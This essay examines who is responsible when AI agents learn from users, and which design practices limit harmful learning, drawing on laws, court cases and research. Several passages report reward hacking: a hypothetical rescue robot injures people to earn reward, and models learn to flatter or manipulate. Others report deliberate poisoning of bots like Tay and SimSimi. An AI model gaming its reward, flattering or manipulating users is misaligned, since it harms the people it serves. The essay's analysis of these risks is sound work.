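Parents shape a child who also learns from other people and will eventually do things no one predicted. We do not blame parents for everything a child says, but we expect them to choose the child's surroundings sensibly and to step in when the child picks up something vile. Lauwaert and Oimann call this role responsibility, a duty that comes with a position. Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky ask much the same of developers when they demand a controlled place for an agent to learn.

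Developers differ from parents in ways that mostly increase the developers' responsibility. They design the agent, can restore an earlier version if it learns something harmful, and can release a million copies of it. They may also earn money each time someone talks to it, which gives them a reason to release it before it is ready.

Children also grow up, and as they become able to answer for their own actions, their parents answer for less of what they do. An agent that cannot take the blame never reaches that point. If its developer's responsibility faded with time, as a parent's does, nobody would take it over.

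### Is it like a dog owner?

Dogs seem a closer comparison, because they learn from whoever feeds them, can surprise even a careful owner, and never become responsible adults. John Sullins, a philosopher of technology, compared robots with guide dogs. When a guide dog does well, people praise its breeder, its trainer and the dog itself. By analogy, an autonomous robot might deserve some of the credit or blame for what it does.

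Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, rejects the analogy between machines and trained dogs. She argues that training can only modify a nature the dog already had, whereas people make all of a machine and are therefore responsible for all of it. She also warns that if courts accepted the analogy, someone who arranged a death by tampering with a spouse's self-driving car could shift part of the blame to the car.

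Balogh considers the objection that a learning machine develops dispositions of its own, as a dog does. She replies that people design how it learns, and quotes Johnson and Verdicchio, who argue that humans have complete knowledge of a robot's circuits and that human coders wrote its software. But people can understand a machine's hardware and code without understanding the machine completely. OpenAI's researchers understood theirs, and still brought out a "bad boy" persona that none of them had written. Balogh's conclusion holds even so, because people had chosen the training text from which the persona came.

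The University of Bergen, summarising Johnson and Verdicchio's paper, also distinguishes robots from animals on the grounds that robots do not suffer. This difference matters for how we treat a robot but less for who pays for the harm it causes, since a dog's owner should compensate the person it bites whether or not the dog was in pain.

For liability, I think the more important difference is who has control after the sale. A breeder has no control over a puppy once it is sold. The owner decides whether to use a lead, so it makes sense for the owner to pay for any harm the dog does. The company behind a companion app can change the companion's character overnight, while the user cannot inspect the model or stop an update. Treating users like dog owners would therefore give a duty to people who have little power to carry it out. A shared model can also spread a habit learned in one home to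 others, whereas a dog that learns to bite does not teach dogs in other homes to do the same.

### What South Korea punished

On 28 April 2021 South Korea's privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab, the maker of Luda, 103.3 million won, then about $92,900. It was the regulator's first sanction against an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data. Jo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* that the sum combined two types of penalty, one of 55.5 million won and one of 47.8 million. The company also had to correct its practices.

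The regulator found eight violations. Besides misusing private messages and posting some of them on GitHub, Scatter Lab had processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent, kept the data of people who had closed their accounts, and collected data from children under 14 without their guardians' consent. The Future of Privacy Forum puts the number of children at more than 200,000.

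Luda's offensive replies set off the controversy, but none of the reported violations concerned what it said. With proper consent for every message, Scatter Lab could have built the same chatbot without breaking these rules. The fine was also small, about 172 won (15 US cents) for each of the 600,000 people whose messages the company used. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that liability gives little incentive to a company that can easily afford to pay, and that public shame sometimes works better. Scatter Lab withdrew Luda more than three months before it was fined.

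### Rules that mention learning

Newer laws differ in how far they deal with learning itself.

| Law | Applies from | On learning | On other matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act | In force before Luda | Lawful grounds for using personal data in training | Privacy, children's data |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Control of feedback loops in high-risk systems | Accuracy, security |
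| EU Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 | Ability to keep learning counts in judging a defect | Compensation for injury and damage |
| China's rules on human-like interaction services | 15 July 2026 | In the 2025 draft, consent before training on conversations | Disclosure, dependence, minors |
| California's companion chatbot law | 1 January 2026 | Nothing | Disclosure, suicide prevention, minors |

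Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act comes closest to the subject. It requires makers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Suppose a virtual tutor gives easier exercises to children from one district. Their records then contain only easy work, so the tutor infers that they are weak and gives them even easier exercises. The maker would have to design the tutor to prevent this feedback loop as far as possible and deal with any that remained. Article 15(5) adds protection against people who deliberately corrupt training data.

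Both duties apply only to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed them. They will apply first to uses on the Act's own list, such as assessing pupils, and later to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The list does not name companion apps, but it includes emotion recognition based on biometric data, so it probably covers an avatar that reads its user's emotions from a camera. Such an avatar could face stricter rules than a text chatbot that learns from its users in the same way.

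The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. Matthias thought nobody could be held responsible in almost exactly this case. The injured child's family would need to prove only that the robot dog was defective and caused the injury, not that Sony was careless.

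The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or private data. It does not cover an insult, or the savings a man loses after his companion flatters him into opening a bar. Part of Matthias's gap also remains in the law because a manufacturer can in many cases escape liability by showing that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may remove that defence.

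### China and California

China's regulator published draft rules on human-like interaction services in December 2025. The draft required providers to make clear that users were talking to a machine, to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and to protect minors. Two other provisions affect what an agent can learn. Providers could not train models on users' conversations without separate consent, and they had to guard their training data against poisoning. The consent rule lets users keep their conversations out of training, but it does not check what an agent learns from users who agree. The final rules may differ from the draft in detail.

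California's law covers chatbots that can sustain a relationship and meet a person's social needs. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must disclose that it is not one. The company must also have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide. When it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours to take a break and take steps against sexual content. Users injured by a violation can sue. These requirements do not prevent a company from rewarding its model for flattery.

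Another California law, in force since the same day, addresses the responsibility gap more directly. People who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend themselves in court by claiming that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm. This is close to Lauwaert and Oimann's position that losing control of a system is not a defence, though being unable to foresee the harm may be one.

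### Is a chatbot a product?

Under American product liability law, an injured person can often win without proving negligence, but only if a product caused the injury. Courts have been reluctant to treat ideas as products. In one case, two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 1991 because product liability law covered the physical book but not the information in it.

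In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida had to apply this distinction to Character.AI. Megan Garcia had sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its characters, killed himself. The judge allowed her product liability claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it.

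The line between design and expression is hard to draw for an agent that learns. Rewarding a model for thumbs-up ratings looks like design, and so does the lack of a filter on what users can teach it. A single flattering sentence from the model looks more like expression, although the reward made it likely. A stranger's sentence that SimSimi repeats is also expression, but SimSimi's makers designed the app to pass such sentences on.

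The Florida ruling came from one trial court at an early stage, so other courts need not follow it. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether the design was defective.

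## Which design practices limit what an agent can absorb?

A visitor might tell a museum's avatar guide that people from a certain country steal the exhibits. The remark can affect other visitors only if the software learns from it, stores it and uses it in other conversations, and if staff miss the problem both in testing and after release. Developers have methods for intervening at each of these points, but researchers have tested few of them on real users.

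| Point | Practice | What it mainly prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Choose the teachers, or ignore people with a bad record | Deliberate corruption | Fewer and less varied teachers |
| Keeping input | Filter messages, or ask users for better replies | Copying of slurs and threats | Loss of harmless jokes and slang |
| Before training | Have people review the proposed lessons | Errors that filters miss | Staff time, some privacy |
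| Sharing | Keep a lesson with the user who taught it | Spread to strangers | Slower learning |
| Before release | Test each version on different kinds of users | Release of a harmful version | Delay |
| After release | Collect complaints, restore an earlier version | Prolonged harm | Loss of good lessons too |

### Choosing the teachers

Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky wanted Microsoft to train Tay with volunteers whose messages the company could regulate. This would keep out most people who want to corrupt an agent. But a small group of volunteers may all talk in similar ways, and an agent that learned only from them would probably understand other people less well.

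Even well-meaning teachers leave out things that matter. In *Ethical Aspects and Challenges for Interactive Task Learning*, Scheutz discusses machines that people teach as they teach one another, by explaining a task and answering questions. Someone who asks a friend to build a fence does not add that the friend shouldn't take apart the neighbour's fence for the wood. Similarly, someone who teaches a robot to cook a Thanksgiving turkey may not mention that the bird should already be dead. Scheutz expects a humanlike voice or avatar to encourage such omissions, because people will assume the machine knows more than it does.

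Scheutz's most extreme example is a robot that learns to search collapsed buildings and report wounded people. When it finds someone unhurt, it injures them so that it can report them and collect its reward. Scheutz admits this sounds almost comically bizarre, but thinks it is hard to prevent without explicitly telling the robot what it must not do.

Language models have made unstated rules less of a problem, because the human writing they learn from makes it fairly clear that people object to having their fences stolen. But a model that knows a rule may still break it if training rewards breaking it, as the experiments with simulated users showed.

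A company whose agent learns from the public can try to identify hostile users and ignore what they teach it. Meta worked on this with BlenderBot 3, a text chatbot that it opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Its researchers found that judging users by everything they had sent generally worked better than judging each message separately, because people who set out to corrupt a bot tend to do so repeatedly. In 2023 Meta trained an updated version, BlenderBot 3x, on users' conversations and feedback. In the company's own tests, people preferred it to the original, and it gave safer replies in difficult conversations.

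A made-up example shows why a user's record helps so much. Suppose a filter flags half of the messages from hostile users and, by mistake, a tenth of those from ordinary users. A company that deletes only flagged messages will keep half of the hostile users' messages. If it waits until each user has sent 20 messages and then ignores everyone with six or more flags, it will exclude about 98% of hostile users and only 1% of ordinary ones.

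The calculation assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent. If the filter misreads a dialect, it will repeatedly flag the same innocent people, and the company may exclude nearly everyone who speaks it. The method also requires a record of what each user has said, so it cannot assess someone who sends three messages and leaves.

By 2026 Meta relied mainly on trained annotators to judge its AI characters' replies. This gave hostile users less direct influence, but gave more to the annotators and the company that instructs them.

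### Should an agent refuse some lessons?

Scheutz asks what would happen if someone tried to teach a machine to take part in terrorism. He calls letting machines follow instructions blindly "a recipe for disaster" and wants them to have mechanisms that block unethical behaviour whatever the teacher says. He does not specify which behaviours they should block.

An agent's refusal to learn is easiest to justify when the lesson would harm a third party, such as a lesson in how to follow a former girlfriend home, and harder when the people teaching it disagree. A 15-year-old might tell the household robot not to reveal when he goes out, while his mother tells it to report this to her. Scheutz raises the problem of families with competing wishes and says there are no good answers yet. Whichever instruction the robot followed, its makers would have taken a position on how much privacy a teenager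 deserves.

The purpose of a lesson matters too. A nurse may want a training avatar to learn how abusive patients talk, so that students can practise staying calm. An agent that refused every lesson containing an insult could not learn this. A safer design would accept her lesson and restrict its use to the training course.

Instruction also has an advantage over praise and scolding, which don't explain why an action is right or wrong. Scheutz points out that a teacher who can use language can state the rule along with the task. The teacher must still know the relevant rule and care enough to mention it.

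### Filtering what the agent keeps

In *Ethical Issues of Conversational Agents* (2021), an opinion requested by the prime minister, France's pilot committee for digital ethics (CNPEN) recommends that manufacturers keep users' insults out of the training data and that agents not answer insults with insults. The committee acknowledges that software has trouble recognising insults, whose meaning depends on context, and calls for research on the problem.

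An imperfect filter can still help a great deal. In the earlier example of a bot with 500 hostile replies and 990 ordinary ones, a filter that removed 95% of the hostile replies and 5% of the ordinary ones would leave 25 hostile replies among about 965, reducing their share from 34% to less than 3%. It would also delete about 50 harmless replies, probably including a disproportionate number of jokes. Some practical evidence also supports filtering. Jabberwacky contributed little to sexual conversations after its developer removed most of the obscene material.

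Filtering does not prevent bad behaviour that comes from rewards. CNPEN gives the example of an agent rewarded for keeping people talking. If users tend to reply when the agent insults them, it may learn to insult them more often. A language model could do this even if the company had deleted every insult its users typed, because it can produce insults learned from other text. The company would have to change the reward as well.

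### How CAiRE learned from corrections

Lin, Xu and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology asked users of their chatbot for better replies, because deleting a bad example does not teach an agent what it should have said. They describe the chatbot, which holds empathetic conversations by text, in *CAiRE* (2019). They started with a language model trained on more than 7,000 unpublished books, then trained it further on small talk and on 25,000 conversations about emotional situations. They also gave it a persona, with sentences such as "i am a good friend of humans".

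CAiRE's replies scored better than those of earlier models on automatic measures, but if a user asked whether it would kill a human, it could answer "yes, I want!" Neither its empathy training nor its friendly persona prevented this answer.

CAiRE's web page had a button for reporting unethical conversations, which the server saved separately. Users could also click an edit button next to the chatbot's reply and type what it should have said. Lin and colleagues then trained the model to imitate these revised replies. Such training can also affect the answers to similar questions, because the model uses the same weights for all of them.

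More than 500 people used CAiRE in one week after its public release, and the researchers received several reports of unethical conversations. Lin and colleagues observed that having CAiRE imitate revised responses can "greatly reduce" unethical ones. They give no figures, so we can't tell how big the reduction was or whether it extended to questions whose answers nobody had corrected.

A correction gives a program far more information than a thumbs-down, which doesn't show what a better reply would have been. But people also taught SimSimi to swear by typing the replies they wanted it to give. A hostile user could just as easily have replaced one of CAiRE's kind answers with a cruel one, and Lin and colleagues describe no check on the revisions. They had presented CAiRE in a keynote at a language-technology conference before releasing it, so some of its first users may have been friendlier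 than Tay's.

### Reviewing lessons before training

A company that lets the public write corrections should have someone read them before they change the agent. If users submit 100,000 corrections a month and a reviewer needs ten seconds for each, the work takes about 280 hours, which two people could do. But if the service sends a million replies a day, reading them all at five seconds each would take more than 170 people working eight hours a day.

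For ordinary conversations, the company can read a random sample. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one harmful conversation, and a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance. Sampling can therefore help detect a problem, but it removes very few of the harmful conversations. It also requires staff to read private messages, which users of a romantic companion may mind a great deal.

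Another language model can read everything, but it may miss the same things as the model it is checking. Williams and colleagues found such a filter helpful but not sufficient, because the chatbot sometimes learned a subtler kind of manipulation instead. Reviewers, human or not, also tend to judge replies one at a time, so they may approve a hundred compliments on poems without noticing that the agent has stopped criticising any of them.

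### Keeping a lesson with one user

Scheutz describes a robot that does not know how to use a drill. As its owner starts to explain, it announces that it has just learned everything it needs from other robots. Scheutz cites evidence that people find such hidden communication eerie. When robots share what they learn, someone who teaches one robot to do something dangerous may also have taught every robot connected to it.

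The simplest protection is to store a lesson in one user's memory and leave the shared model unchanged. If a man teaches his agent to sneer at his brother-in-law, only he and any guests who talk to it will hear the result. This follows from how the software works, so it needs little experimental support. The drawbacks are that thousands of users may have to teach their agents the same useful facts, and that the agent still repeats the man's contempt back to him.

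A company could wait to share a lesson until several people have taught it separately. If 1% of teachers are hostile, the chance that three chosen at random are all hostile is one in a million. But the people who exchanged instructions for corrupting Tay were not acting independently, and three of them could easily have submitted the same sentence. A widely held prejudice would also pass this test, even without coordination.

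### Testing before release

CNPEN wants developers to look for ethical problems in every technical choice and to evaluate their solutions in realistic conditions. For an agent that learns, the tests should include people who might bring out its worst behaviour. General test questions did not reveal the harm in the models that misled gullible users or in the models that misbehaved only when their instructions mentioned coding. If a companion has learned from a hostile forum, developers should therefore test it with conversations that sound like that forum.

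Developers can also begin testing during training. If a model learns most of its task before it starts to misbehave, as in Schreiber and Goldstein's 2026 experiments, the tests would show developers when to stop. This would go further than the work on CAiRE, whose makers reported no measurements of what each round of correction changed.

Developers need many tests to rule out rare faults. If an agent gives no abusive reply in 30,000 test conversations, developers can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000, as long as the tests resemble real use. Other language models can play the users, which keeps the cost down. But if the agent continues to learn from the public, the result applies only to the version tested, so developers must repeat the tests after each update.

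### Watching the agent and undoing a lesson

CNPEN recommends that users be able to flag unwanted replies and that developers then modify the agent. This works well for abuse that the user dislikes but badly for flattery, because a user who enjoys hearing that his business plan is brilliant has no reason to flag the reply.

Developers also need records to trace an agent's bad behavior to its source. The committee wants agents to save parts of their conversations for security or as evidence, and accepts that this conflicts with protecting personal data. It doesn't say how much they should save. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a list of the conversations each version of the agent learned from, but delete the conversations themselves after a set period.

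How easily a developer can undo what an agent has learned depends on where the agent stored it. Staff can delete a sentence from a database or a note from the agent's memory of a user. If training has changed the weights, the practical remedy is usually to restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about 24 hours. If a company trains its agent every week and discovers in week six that the data from week three were poisoned, restoring the version from week two removes the effects of that data, but also everything useful the agent learned in the next four weeks.

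Some users will object to losing the character they know. CNPEN notes that naming an agent makes it seem like an individual, which can make erasing its memory seem morally questionable. A companion's makers have to weigh the distress of a sudden change against the harm of leaving the agent as it is. They could at least explain what they removed and let users keep the harmless memories from their own interactions with it.

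### Precautions for faces and bodies

Telling users that a character is artificial has a limited effect on what it learns from them. CNPEN considers this disclosure necessary but says it cannot remove all the effects of humanlike design, since some people become emotionally involved with an agent they know is a machine. Disclosure also does not stop hostile users from teaching an agent offensive material. The people who made Tay recite slogans knew it was a bot and found it funny for that reason.

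The committee also wants users to be told that an agent adapts to them and what data it collects. This could help someone decide what to confide to a companion, though it might encourage a troll. Nobody seems to have measured how telling users this changes what they teach the agent.

Physical behaviour needs its own limits. Scheutz says that a robot should not move quickly in a crowd, approach people with a knife pointing at them, or grab a screwdriver from its teacher's hand. Developers could make such limits permanent, so that no lesson or reward can change them. A care robot, for example, might learn when a resident likes to talk but have a fixed rule that it must ask before touching anyone. The rule would make the robot less spontaneous, and a resident who likes hugs would have to agree to each one.

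Developers could let an on-screen avatar's words change through learning but restrict its gestures to a fixed set. The avatar then could not learn from users' approval to copy their posture, though its movements might become repetitive. Developers can also avoid using facial expressions as a reward. CNPEN points out that reinforcement learning can count smiles, laughter and nods as signs of success, and asks developers to use emotion detection only as far as an agent's purpose requires. A museum guide, for example, probably doesn't need emotion detection.

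BabyX's makers did not give the general public access to the simulated infant because they worried that treating it cruelly might harm users. This restriction also prevented strangers from teaching it. Nobody is known to have corrupted BabyX, but it had so few users that this is only weak evidence that the restriction worked.

The proposed ethics committee could check both how people treat BabyX and what it has learned from them. It would have to repeat its reviews, because BabyX's makers planned to make its brain model more complex. Its members would need to understand the software. A company-appointed committee may also be reluctant to stop the company's main project.

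A character's apparent gender can influence what people say to it, and so what it learns. Wambsganss, Höch and colleagues (2021) note in *Ethical Design of Conversational Agents* that most agents have feminine characteristics, which are supposed to make users like them more but also reinforce gender roles. CNPEN recommends fair defaults for an agent's name, pronouns and voice, and wants people to be able to change them on a private agent. In a museum, a company could alternate male and female guides, or use a non-human character such as a whale. Either choice might reduce sexual harassment, but the agents would still need filters, because people harass male and bodiless agents too.

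There is less evidence about apparent age. A childlike character may lead some people to speak gently, but it may also attract others who want to talk to a child about sex. Its makers therefore have good reason to prevent it from learning any sexual content, including content that an adult character might acceptably learn. The user's age also matters. CNPEN asks public authorities to assess and regulate conversational toys because a toy that answers can affect a young child's language and emotions.

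### What people find unacceptable

Developers could also ask people what they want an agent to do with the information they share. For *A principlist-based study of the ethical design and acceptability of artificial social agents*, Richards, Vythilingam and Formosa (2022) surveyed 268 people in 2020, mostly first-year psychology students in Australia. The participants read about an AI doll for a shy eight-year-old girl, a personal assistant and an online therapist, and talked to Sam, an animated guide for new students. They rated each behaviour from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral.

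| Behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The doll uses the girl's data to determine suitable careers | 1.92 |
| The doll answers for her in a chat group | 2.41 |
| Sam signs a student up to a study group without asking | 2.61 |
| The assistant replies to personal messages automatically | 2.66 |
| The doll's makers use the girl's conversations to improve it | 3.16 |
| People become emotionally dependent on AI | 3.26 |
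| Authorities shut down an AI that people depend on | 3.88 |
| Sam pretends to remember being a student | 3.93 |
| The therapist reports a suicidal user against the user's wishes | 4.23 |
| Sam shares what it learned from students, without identifying them | 4.51 |
| The therapist reads emotions and remembers past conversations | 4.77 |
| The assistant discourages discrimination | 5.13 |
| The assistant can explain its recommendations | 5.51 |

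The participants objected more to agents that acted for people without asking than to agents that remembered what people said. Sam chose a study group to suit the student's preferences and learning style, and participants still disliked it. In *The Ethical Acceptability of Artificial Social Agents*, a shorter paper on part of the survey, Vythilingam, Richards and Formosa (2022) suggest that asking users for their preferences may not be enough to make a personalised agent acceptable. An agent that has learned what someone likes should probably still ask before acting on it.

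Learning from an eight-year-old girl's conversations scored 1.35 points lower than sharing anonymous lessons from students. This may be because of her age, because nothing was said about removing her name, or because people distrust talking dolls. The scenarios differed in several ways, so the survey cannot separate these explanations. Ratings also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.71 for using the girl's conversations, so a fair number of participants had no objection.

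The answers barely changed when participants imagined someone close to them as the user. But participants were judging short descriptions and one brief conversation, and might feel differently after a year with a companion. Answers from students in Sydney also do not tell us what children or elderly people in care homes would say. Even a representative survey would show only what people accept, and many people accept flattery even when it isn't good for them.

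### Three ways to build values in

CNPEN gives developers relatively specific instructions, such as keeping insults out of the training data. Its opinion contains 13 recommendations, 10 design principles and 11 research questions. The committee leaves many decisions to be made case by case and offers little evidence that its recommendations work.

Deborah Richards and the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum rely on three broader principles: accountability, responsibility and transparency. *The ethics of using pedagogical agents in intelligent tutoring systems*, a summary of their 2019 article on the British Educational Research Association's website, applies them to animated tutors. A tutor could remember every question a pupil asked and every answer the pupil got wrong. Richards and Dignum ask whether it should, and whether a teacher, parent or future employer should ever see the record. They want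 developers to analyse and report on the three principles at every stage of development. Unlike a filter on insults, such reports could show who decided to keep a pupil's mistakes and why, but they would not necessarily prevent a bad decision.

Neither approach settles whose values an agent should have. Value-sensitive design tries to do so by asking the people a technology will affect. A company making a companion agent for care homes might learn that residents want it to pick up their rude jokes, that nurses don't want it to repeat them to visitors, and that families don't want it to remember old quarrels. The company could then have the agent keep a private memory of jokes for each resident and let residents delete its memories of the quarrels.

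Wambsganss and colleagues drew preliminary design principles from 87 papers and 11 interviews with students and professionals, guided by the OECD's principles for AI. In *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework* (2023), Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot propose workshops in which developers and other affected people use canvases and cards in three activities, each of which produces something developers can use to build the agent. The workshops take time, and technical staff sometimes see such exercises as an extra burden. Sadek and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether a finished product embodies a value. They planned to evaluate their framework with interviews and a user survey but had no results yet.

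### Does a filter just impose the developer's values?

One objection to all these practices is that a developer who blocks bad lessons is only replacing the users' values with its own, and this is partly true. A filter for "abuse" could have stopped SimSimi from repeating Thai users' criticism of their politicians. Microsoft's rule that Zo should not discuss religion affected people who mentioned the Quran more than those who mentioned Christianity. Even developers who organise a workshop choose whom to invite, and 11 interviews cannot represent the public.

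But without a filter, the agent may not reflect its users' values either. A few determined trolls can supply much of what it stores, and training on approval can teach it to flatter people even when most of them approve of honesty. A developer who doesn't intervene in these processes is still deciding who influences the agent most.

The objection is stronger against filters that suppress opinions on which decent people disagree than against filters that stop threats or keep sexual messages away from children. Developers can reduce the problem by applying stricter rules to lessons shared with other users' agents than to lessons that stay with one user. A user could then have a sarcastic companion without making other people's companions sarcastic. Private lessons would still need some limits, because an agent can encourage its own user to self-harm.

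Developers could also publish their filtering rules and let users appeal. Trolls could evade published rules more easily, so some details might have to stay secret. But a user in Bangkok could at least find out whether an agent had rejected her lesson because it was obscene or because it criticised a minister.
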